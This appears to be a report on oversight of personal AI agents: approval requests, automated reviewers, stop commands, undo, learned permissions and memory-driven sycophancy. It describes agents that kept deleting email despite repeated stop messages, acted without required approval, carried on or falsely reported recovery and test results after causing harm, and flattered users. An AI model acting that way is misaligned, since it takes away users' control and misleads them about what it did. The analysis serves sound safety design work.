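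These results favour asking the user when the limits are unclear. Only Ana knows what she meant by "whatever she needs", and she can answer "Does that include the passports?" in a few seconds. Yang and colleagues also recommend asking for clarification, though they didn't measure how often an agent would need to.

### Whether a model should replace the user's approval

The main argument for automated review is that it improves on what people do now. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. For many users, the alternative to an automated reviewer is hardly any review at all. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's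 own staff.

How much a reviewer helps depends on which miss rate applies. Take again a $10,000 transfer with a 1% chance of error, an expected loss of $100:

| Who checks the transfer | Share of errors missed | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A tired user | 95% | $95 |
| A reviewer, at AmPermBench's rate | 70% | $70 |
| A user with a display of the consequences | 24% | $24 |
| A reviewer, at Anthropic's March rate | 17% | $17 |

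None of these rates comes from real payments, so their order matters more than the amounts. An automated reviewer does better than a tired user in either case, but it does better than an attentive user with good information only if most requests are clear. Anthropic similarly conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. In August it reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

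Some professional users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who let the reviewer handle routine work but forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings. One of them goes back to manual approval for anything that affects another team. Ana could similarly leave searches and drafts to the reviewer and approve every message to a stranger herself.

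The main objection to automated reviewers is that people can't see or contest the standards they apply. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to rely on a model's judgement, which users had little control over. They suspect that a hidden reviewer allowed Claude to create the email draft under the "Needs approval" setting. When they asked Claude why it hadn't requested approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. Codex let users turn Auto-review on and off, but only for all tools at once, so they couldn't use it for web requests while still approving email actions themselves.

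The objection is weaker for programmers. Claude Code can print its default rules and lets users edit what the reviewer trusts, blocks and exempts, and OpenAI has published Auto-review's source code. Someone who uses an agent to plan a holiday is unlikely to read the rules or the code. A plain list of what the reviewer allows without asking, with a way to change each item, would help them more.

Even with a published standard, users would be more likely to notice wrong blocks than wrong approvals. Ana may notice a wrong block because the agent changes course or comes back to her, but after a wrong approval it carries on as usual. She might not learn that the passports had been sent until the apartment owner thanked her for them. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done, but unless such a record also shows which actions a reviewer allowed and why, she can't tell whether her instructions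 were misread or she gave permission and forgot.

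## Interrupting an assistant and undoing what it did

Approval requests, standing rules and automated reviewers all let some harmful actions through. Ana can then stop the agent partway or try to repair what it has done, but she has to notice the problem while the agent is still working, or at least before a refund deadline passes.

### The email-deletion case

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was the safety researcher whose agent deleted her email without asking. On 23 February 2026 she described trying to stop the agent, OpenClaw. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier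 parts with a summary so that the rest would fit into the model's input. Her instruction was lost in the process.

At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to repeat until all the old mail was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

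Two safeguards failed. The first was her rule, which existed only as text in the conversation. Zhong and colleagues found lost instructions like this in 28 of their 290 reports. They point out that a better model alone can't solve the problem, because the instruction is no longer in its input.

The second was the stop command. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) quotes a reply on X saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, and that she would have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. None of the messages in her screenshots was just that word. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), for a version numbered for the following day, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that halt the agent. Her messages arrived but did not halt the agent, and these additions suggest that the harness had treated them as ordinary conversation.

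The new version still requires the stop phrase to be the whole message. That prevents "stop at the bakery" from ending a task, but "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the phrases in the notes. A stop button would avoid the problem because a frightened person wouldn't have to remember the right words.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post had almost 10 million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress.

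### What a stop command has to do

To interrupt an agent, the user first has to notice that something is wrong, and agents can work very fast. A headline in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is about a coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 of them. Some products also make it hard to intervene before the agent has finished. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found this problem in 5 of 30 agents, including 2 of the 5 that worked in a browser.

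The command then has to reach the harness without depending on the model to read and follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. The agent's reply doesn't prove that it has stopped. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an experiment on halting agents mid-task, separately scores whether the agent issues no further commands and whether its final message mentions the halt.

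Everything the agent has started or planned must also stop. Under the rules in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), once the harness accepts a stop, it may not start new tool calls or send new requests to the model. It must also withdraw any open approval requests and stop any helper agents working on parts of the task. Suppose Ana calls off the Lisbon trip and stops the agent while a request to buy the $2,300 tickets is open. If the request stays on her phone, she could approve it by accident an hour later.

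A harness that checks for a stop request only once per step can run one more tool call after the user asks it to stop, so it is safer to check before every tool call and every request to the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing a stop at each phase of the agent's work and repeating some of these tests thirty times to catch faults that depend on timing.

A stop can also come after the airline has received the payment. The harness then has to record what happened, a requirement that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* still lists as open. If the record wrongly shows the payment as cancelled, the agent might buy the tickets again when Ana restarts the task.

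Ending the whole task isn't always best, because it could leave Ana with flights to Lisbon and none home. The Singapore Consensus therefore calls for ways to pause or redirect an agent as well as stop it. A user can also take over, for example by finishing the booking in the browser, and then hand the rest of the task back to the agent.

Finally, a stopped agent still has access to Ana's accounts and could start another task the next morning unless she withdraws that access. Meta says Muse's users can disconnect a service whenever they want. Ana could also revoke the agent's access through her email provider, which works even if the harness doesn't respond. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that a program cut off from one tool may retry or find another route, so she should also log the agent's browser out of her email. Switching off the model doesn't necessarily help, because the surrounding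 program keeps running, as do any tool calls the model has already issued.

### How experienced users supervise

The best evidence on how often people interrupt agents comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

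Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. However, it doesn't show that they catch more harmful actions, because the study didn't measure how many they missed.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

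The increase has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The default settings at the time also required new users to approve each action, so they had less need to interrupt. And both averages could have risen even if people weren't watching the sessions they had set to automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, arguing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

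Independent data suggests that most correction happens after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses logs that developers chose to share from public coding projects. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, but they objected to or corrected the result after about 46% of prompts. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt.

The Anthropic figures therefore show a different way of supervising, but we don't know whether it is better. It suits programmers, who can test code before they release it. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where results are harder to check. If Ana corrected her agent after 46% of her requests, many of those corrections would come after it had sent the email. The February figures are also from before Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default, so automatic approval then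 often meant no review.

### What a user can undo

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' software were irreversible. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the harm with a known outcome was unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. Anthropic's figure covers all actions, while the others cover only cases that went wrong badly enough for someone to write about them. A low share of irreversible actions is therefore weak evidence of how much of the harm users can repair.

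The type of action makes a large difference:

| Action | What the user can undo | What makes it more reversible | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Almost everything, if an earlier version survives | Snapshots, or holding changes for review | Work done since the last snapshot |
| Calendar entry | The entry itself | A change history, and a delay before notifying others | An appointment slot that someone else has taken |
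| Purchase | Often the payment, before a deadline | Refundable bookings, free returns, single-use cards | Fees, lost time, higher prices |
| Sent message | Very little once someone has read it | A delay before sending | What the recipient now knows |
| Disclosed secret | Nothing, though the user can replace a password | Keeping the secret from the agent, or using credentials that expire | A passport number or home address in a stranger's hands |

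A single-use card prevents a shop from charging the same number again, but it doesn't recover the first payment. Meta says that Muse's purchases through Link also come with free returns and a return guarantee, but only if they are eligible. Ana would have to check whether plane tickets are eligible.

A delay can give the user time to cancel a message. If the agent waits ten minutes before emailing the itinerary, Ana may notice that it chose the wrong Maria. The delay doesn't help if she is asleep, so non-urgent messages could be held until she next opens the app. Deletions can be reversible for a while too. Yue's screenshots show the agent moving mail to the trash, and email services commonly keep trashed messages for some time before erasing them. An agent that can move mail to the trash but can't empty the trash does much less damage when a stop command fails.

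Secrets need protection before the agent reads them, because some leaks can't be undone. Ana can change a leaked password, but she can't easily replace her children's passport numbers, and she can't make a stranger forget her address.

### Snapshots and trial runs

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes for review. It puts each edited file in a separate store and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees its own changes and continues working as if they had been applied to the real files. Only the user can commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort, which discards them.

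YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them during the review.

Ordinary version control, which programmers use to restore old files, offers weaker protection. It typically covers only selected files in one project, while 42% of the harm in the reports reached beyond the project. It also keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. A personal agent's snapshots should therefore be kept where the agent can't change them.

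YoloFS treats reading differently from writing because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. If a malicious program tries to read the user's login key, the file system blocks it and asks the user, whatever command the program came from. It lets the program change files, since the user can discard the changes later.

A trial run is another way to delay the real action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command in a sandbox, records what changed and gives the record to an automated reviewer. In one case, a database update the user requested would also have deleted three tables. The trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. The sandbox added about half a second to each command the reviewer allowed. A personal agent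 could test a calendar change this way, but a trial run of an email can't show how the recipient will react.

### When undo can replace approval

Undo helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. Let q be the chance of that and u the cost of undoing the action. As before, L is the loss if a mistake stands and d is the chance that the user catches it when asked. For each mistake, asking first prevents an average loss of d × L, and undo prevents q × (L − u). Undo therefore protects the user better when

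q × (L − u) > d × L

Suppose Ana's assistant books a $300 hotel room that she can cancel with $5 worth of effort. If she catches only 13.6% of mistakes when asked to approve bookings, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, undoing is better as long as she notices more than about 14% of wrong bookings before the cancellation deadline. If she sees a clear display of the consequences and catches 76% when asked, undoing is better only if she notices more than about 77%. Undoing also saves her from having to approve every correct booking.

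People may notice mistakes more often afterwards than beforehand. In the reports on coding agents that showed whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. These figures probably overstate q, because people can't report harm they never discover, and a missing folder is easier to spot than a booking for the wrong week.

The user also can't rely on the agent to point out the mistake. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. The harness should therefore use its own record of tool calls to list what changed and how long the user has to undo it.

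Undo can't replace approval when the harm is immediate or when someone else has already received a message or secret. It is also a poor substitute when many small changes would take hours to reverse. A delay before the action can help in these cases. It also gives people time to reconsider their own requests, which matters most for vulnerable users.

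## Learning when to ask from each user's behaviour

By the end of the Lisbon trip, Ana has answered dozens of requests from her agent. She approved most of them immediately, rewrote a few messages before they went out, refused a lounge pass and complained about a hotel room with one bed. The agent could use this history to decide which questions to keep asking her.

To learn when to ask, the harness would record Ana's response to each proposed action, along with details such as the recipient and the data involved. A separate program would then predict her answer to each new request. The agent would go ahead if the program predicted approval with high confidence, drop the action if it predicted refusal with high confidence, and otherwise ask her. Maes's email agent worked in much the same way in 1994. In the simple rule for when to ask, p is the chance that an action is unwanted, and the program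 estimates it separately for each person. The less Ana's answers reflect what she actually wants, the less reliable the estimate is.

### Why one default doesn't suit everyone

People disagree about what an agent may do without asking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people in the United States train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. They could share or withhold each piece of data, either always or just this once.

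Participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel alone, they chose it in 43.9% of decisions about sharing data with a calendar, but only 17.8% of those about cloud storage, which held passport scans and visas. They withheld passport information 54% of the time, although many tasks needed it. An agent that always asked about passports would needlessly interrupt people who were happy to share them, and one that never asked would get about half of the decisions wrong.

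Programmers differ just as much. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 22.4% wanted the agent to ask every time and 20.6% approved requests by default.

Users can write down their preferences as standing rules only if they already know them. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a coding agent that learns how much oversight its user wants, points out that developers often discover their preferences only after working with an agent for a while. The same developer may also want strict control over some files and very little over others. An agent that learns from the user's behaviour can pick up such distinctions as they emerge, so the user doesn't have to think of them in advance.

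### How well software predicts a person's answers

Wu and colleagues tested whether software could predict some of their participants' answers from the others. They combined collaborative filtering with a language model. Collaborative filtering works like film recommendations: it finds people who made similar choices and assumes that they will agree on other choices too. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions, along with examples of the person's past decisions and a short description of the person, including their age range and attitude to privacy. It then predicts whether the person would share the data.

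The combined system correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people, but always predicting "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the decisions were to share. Even a short history helped a great deal, raising the system's accuracy from 66.9% with no past decisions to 77.7% with a person's answers to between one and four questions.

The system can also leave a decision to the user when it isn't confident. This makes it much more accurate, but it then decides far fewer requests:

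| For every 100 decisions | Decided by the system | Decided wrongly | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| System always decides | 100 | about 15 | 0 |
| System decides only when confident | about 26 | 1 or 2 | about 74 |

An agent that asked only when unsure would therefore still have asked about three-quarters of these requests. If it had never asked, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

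Accuracy varied widely between users, from 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth to 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. One person usually shared data about travel, health and their home, but withheld it for shopping, finance and social life. The system was right about this person only 49% of the time, no better than chance. People whose choices differ a lot from one area to another are harder to predict, and a single default also suits them least.

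Another limit is that the test included only decisions that people had marked "always" or "never". The researchers left out answers that applied to one occasion only, which were more than half of the total. The test therefore shows how well software can predict whether someone with a settled view will share data, but not whether it can recognise when someone would rather decide for themselves. The choices were also hypothetical.

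An agent that perfectly predicted its user's decisions would also copy the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. If Ana approves sending her date of birth to a restaurant because the request makes it look necessary, the agent may learn to send it to every restaurant.

### From one decision to a broader rule

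A prediction applies to one request, but an agent can also turn Ana's answer into a rule for later requests. Two of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, IsolateGPT and GAAP, already treat each decision as a change of policy and apply it to later requests automatically. It is difficult to work out which later requests the decision should cover.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving users in such decisions. They tested six permission assistants with simulated users in three scenarios. User input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, but no design worked best in every scenario. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

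In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails the agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and often only the user can tell. Suppose Ana recognises her cousin and approves. The safest conclusion is that this cousin is allowed to have these details. A rule that all relatives are allowed to have the family's plans would save more questions, but the agent would have to decide who is a relative, which it couldn't do before. The next request might come from a stranger who uses the family's surname.

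### Acting first or asking first

An agent that stops asking too soon can lose its user's trust even when its work is correct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of initiative. An agent can prepare material, suggest an action and wait for approval, or carry out the action without asking.

The researchers gave 30 students and professionals records of a simulated week with an agent. Participants put themselves in the user's place and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. In one record, the user had told the agent to get confirmation before adding any language-review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asked first. On day 4 it added a session that was correct and clashed with nothing, but it didn't ask.

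Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent switched from following the user's preference to ignoring it, but rose by only 1.27 when the agent switched back. If an agent ignored the preference once and then followed it again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start, even though participants considered its last action appropriate.

Participants minded a needless question less than an unapproved action. They chose between an agent that followed the user's preference about asking but left out a detail and one that did complete work but ignored the preference. When the user had wanted to approve the action, participants chose the agent that asked first 68.3% of the time, despite the missing detail. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, they chose the agent that did so only 15% of the time, and otherwise chose the one that asked needlessly but did complete work. But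 one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

These results favour extending an agent's autonomy slowly and withdrawing it quickly. Ana's agent could begin by suggesting messages for her to send to the apartment owner, and send routine ones itself only after she agreed. After a single complaint, it would go back to suggesting them. The evidence is limited because participants were judging somebody else's agent and most had used AI agents before. The users in the records also stated their preferences outright, while a learning agent has to infer them.

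Current models often get the level wrong even when they have the user's history. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, the best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preferred level 52.4% of the time. Across all nine models, 77% of the tasks the user had delegated ended without a valid attempt to carry them out, which may reflect a lack of ability as much as caution. Language models that rated the agents' behaviour barely penalised such mismatches, and gave Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5 for trust. A developer who relied on those ratings could easily miss a problem that people notice at once.

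### What an approval shows

Learning from approvals assumes that people approve what they want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may only show tiredness, but such approvals may also only show habit or time pressure. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests looked familiar, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing to finish something. These practitioners used coding agents, but people answering requests on their phones have at least as many reasons to hurry.

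Yan's experiment shows more directly that people approve actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants said how an agent should handle some example actions. In the group that set its own rules, the agent later asked about 56 overreaching actions that matched examples the person had answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of these actions, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but a learning agent would have recorded all 24 as things its user wanted.

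A calculation shows how little a quick approval reveals. It is only an illustration, because it mixes two data sources. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of all requests. Nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, so the 97% can stand in for the approval rate for harmless actions. Each approval then multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by

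0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

One approval therefore lowers the odds of danger by only about 11%. If the user approves the same kind of action ten times, and each approval is independent of the others, the odds fall to 0.89¹⁰, or about 31% of their starting value. If a tired user approves 95% of dangerous actions, ten approvals lower the odds only to about 81% of their starting value. One denial multiplies the odds by about 4.5, because users deny 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones.

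| Ana's response | Odds of danger, compared with the start | Chance of danger, if it was 1% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 89% | 0.89% |
| Ten independent approvals | 31% | 0.32% |
| Ten independent approvals when tired | 81% | 0.81% |
| One denial | 453% | 4.4% |

At these rates, it takes about 13 independent approvals to offset one denial. An agent that gave all of Ana's answers equal weight, and stopped asking once nine out of ten were approvals, would ignore most of the evidence in the one denial.

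Real approvals aren't independent. Ana may read the first request carefully and approve the next nine because they look the same. Those nine then add no information, and the odds of danger stay at 89% of their starting value instead of falling to 31%. The requests may also share a flaw, such as not showing what is in an attachment, which would make her miss a passport scan the tenth time for the same reason as the first. A distraction that lasts through all ten requests would also affect every answer.

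Ten approvals are also weak evidence about an eleventh action that differs in some important way. Ana may have been right to approve ten messages to the apartment owner about towels and keys, but that doesn't mean the agent may send the owner a bank statement.

Denials are more informative, but the agent can still misread them. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If Ana refuses a $180 hotel room, she may dislike the price or the hotel, or she may not want to book anything until her sister has confirmed the dates. An edit is often clearer. If she removes a phone number from a draft message, the edit shows that she read the message and what she objected to.

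Once the agent stops asking about a kind of action, it can learn only from complaints, not from approvals and denials, and Ana can't complain about a message she doesn't know it sent. If the agent treats her silence as approval, it will become more confident in a mistaken permission the longer she fails to notice the mistake. The agent could reduce this problem by occasionally asking about actions it expects her to approve, to check whether its predictions still hold.

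### Safer ways to learn

An agent can limit its learning to decisions that its user has clearly thought about. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a clear display of the consequences approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, one approval cuts the odds of danger to about 28% of their starting value, a slightly larger reduction than ten ordinary approvals produce in the calculation above. Most users would probably be less alert than those participants, but the difference between considered and ordinary approvals is large enough to matter. The agent would have fewer examples to learn from, though Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a few good examples can teach an agent a lot.

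Recognising a considered decision is harder. An edit or a choice between two options is good evidence of one. An explicit "always" is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often choose it just to stop the requests, as most of those who tried Conleash had done.

The agent can also ask before it widens a permission. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the agent could propose a rule for that recipient and still ask about new ones. After several approved messages to the apartment owner, Ana's agent might ask whether it can send her routine replies about the stay without checking. The question should include an example of a message the agent could send under the rule and one it would still ask about. Since one such question could replace dozens of others, Ana can take the time to read it properly. But she could still accept it by reflex, so the proposed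 rule should be narrow. No study has tested whether people judge these proposals better than they judge single actions.

Letting learned permissions expire limits the damage from a wrong inference. Permission to write to the apartment owner could end when Ana gets home, and permission to reorder groceries could end after three months or when the company changes the model behind the agent. But expiry can't undo anything the agent did before then, and each renewal means asking the user again. Expiry works best for permissions with a natural end, such as those needed only for a trip.

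The most dependable remedy is to exclude some actions from learning, so that the agent always asks about them, however many times the user has approved them. *Hedwig* separates hard boundaries, which software should enforce, from softer guidelines that an agent can learn. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out types of data on which people disagree strongly, such as passport documents and bank details. Many people already have firm limits like these. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Ana's agent might always ask about payments above a certain amount, messages to new recipients and anything that contains the children's documents.

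The drawback is that the agent will keep asking about these actions, even after Ana has approved them many times. It can still learn good times to ask. Oh and colleagues gave participants a choice between reviewing an agent's work straight away, which would take ten minutes, and having the agent do the work overnight. Neither option threatened a deadline, and participants preferred to wait in 64.4% of cases. If Ana reads carefully at breakfast and approves everything in the evening, the agent could save its less urgent questions for the morning.

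## Memory, trust and privacy in a personalised assistant

To learn that Ana reads carefully at breakfast, an agent has to keep a record of her habits. The same memory holds her son's allergy, the name of her bank and many of her opinions. These details affect how readily the agent contradicts her and how closely she checks its work. They also give her a reason to keep anyone else from seeing what the agent is doing.

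### When memory makes a model agree

Memory can help an agent notice a risk that a stranger would miss. Someone who knew nothing about Ana's family would book a restaurant famous for its almond cakes, while her agent could warn her. But the memory also contains Ana's beliefs, and language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them even when that makes the answer less accurate. If Ana once remarked that travel insurance is a waste of money, the agent may not mention insurance when she buys $2,300 of non-refundable tickets.

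Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured both effects. They generated about 600 conversations in which a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. Five models then answered a related question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model was right without any history but switched to the user's mistaken option once it had some. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

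| What the model received | Sycophancy on moral questions | Sycophancy on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Each moral question had two options and a widely agreed right answer. GPT-5.2 got 94.8% of them right with no history and 55.7% with notes from Mem0, which is little better than guessing. The effect on science and medicine questions was small.

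The notes did more harm than the conversation itself because they left out most of it. A memory system might record a user's belief but omit the assistant's explanation of why the belief is wrong. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange.

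Accurate memories helped about as much as mistaken ones hurt. When the simulated user had been right, models that first got a moral question wrong switched to the correct answer 72–87% of the time, compared with 38–43% for questions on science and medicine. In all these tests, each model received only a few notes, nearly all of them about the question, so one stray opinion among thousands of notes about Ana might matter less.

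Real conversations also produce the effect, though not in every model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes and recorded how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile of a student raised this measure by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, which became more agreeable only when given the conversations themselves. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

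In the largest comparison, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. They distinguished warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, from roughly 22% to 29%. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else changed little, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message. Placing a long, unrelated conversation between the profile and the message cut the increase to 2.42 points.

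In that experiment, the profile had the same average effect on high-stakes messages as on medium-stakes ones, so the models didn't become more resistant when more depended on the answer. They were also least likely to correct people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Even without a profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% with these users and 14.0% with the most receptive ones.

The 14 models did not include Muse Spark, the model Muse launched with. All the experiments measured answers, not actions, but an answer can easily lead to an action. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, includes cases in which a model confirms a memory that it doesn't have. If Ana said, "You know I always let you pay the deposit first," an agreeable agent might act on a permission she never gave. *PersistBench* (2026) covers models that defer to users who have claimed expertise,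 even when those users are clearly wrong. An agent that remembers Ana's law degree might not question her reading of a rental contract.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers withhold or rewrite profiles when a task calls for correction. Withholding the whole profile would also hide the nut allergy, so it would be better to separate facts about Ana from her opinions. A harness could also ask the model each question twice, with and without those opinions, and show her both answers if they differed. The experiments above make much the same comparison, but they don't test it as a safeguard. Asking twice would double the cost of each question, which is a reason to reserve it for decisions such as signing a lease.

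### Whether personalisation makes people less careful

Ana has good reason to trust an agent about restaurants if it remembers the allergy. But she may also start to trust it about contracts, where remembering the allergy makes it no more accurate. She would then be less likely to catch an unwanted action when the agent asked for her approval.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no reliable advantage.

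A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. It found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the average shift in opinion, while training a model to persuade had a far larger effect. Both studies were about political and social questions, on which people may hold firmer views than on which hotel to book. A personal agent also has far more information about its user than the models in either study had.

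Personalisation could also increase trust indirectly, by making the agent more agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with models. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the flattering model more. But in an experiment cited by Jain and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreement raised trust in a model with a neutral manner and lowered it in a friendly one, because the combination seemed insincere.

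An assistant can also lose users' trust by showing that it knows too much about them. Jain and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models on individuals' social media posts, and many participants called the results creepy or invasive. Some of Meta's own employees have reacted similarly to Muse. In *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, Ma (2026) reports that one employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Feeling watched may lead users to check the agent's work more closely or disconnect an account, which they have less reason to do when they find the agent thoughtful.

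The evidence is therefore strong that memory can make models more agreeable, but mixed on whether agreement increases trust. None of these experiments tested whether people are more likely to approve harmful actions from an agent that knows them. A direct test would show people the same wrong booking with and without a personal justification, such as "I chose this hotel because its kitchen is free of nuts", and compare how often they refuse it. Until this is tested, designers should be wary of adding personal justifications to approval requests. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a more informative display could make people surer of wrong answers, and a reason tailored to Ana might do the same.

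### What the company can see

If neither the agent nor Ana notices a mistake, the company that runs the agent might. To do so, it would need to see some of what the agent is doing, and therefore some of her email, her bank account and her children's documents. That data also includes information about people who never agreed to this. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory can hold information about friends and relatives. If Ana's agent stores information about her sister, her sister can't change the settings to stop it, because the account is Ana's.

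A Meta vice president said company policies forbid Meta to look inside a Muse user's virtual computer, but acknowledged that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Users therefore have to trust Meta to follow its policies. Sheasha adds that limited data leaves the virtual computer so that the main model can process it and Meta can monitor the service. Meta can also train its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

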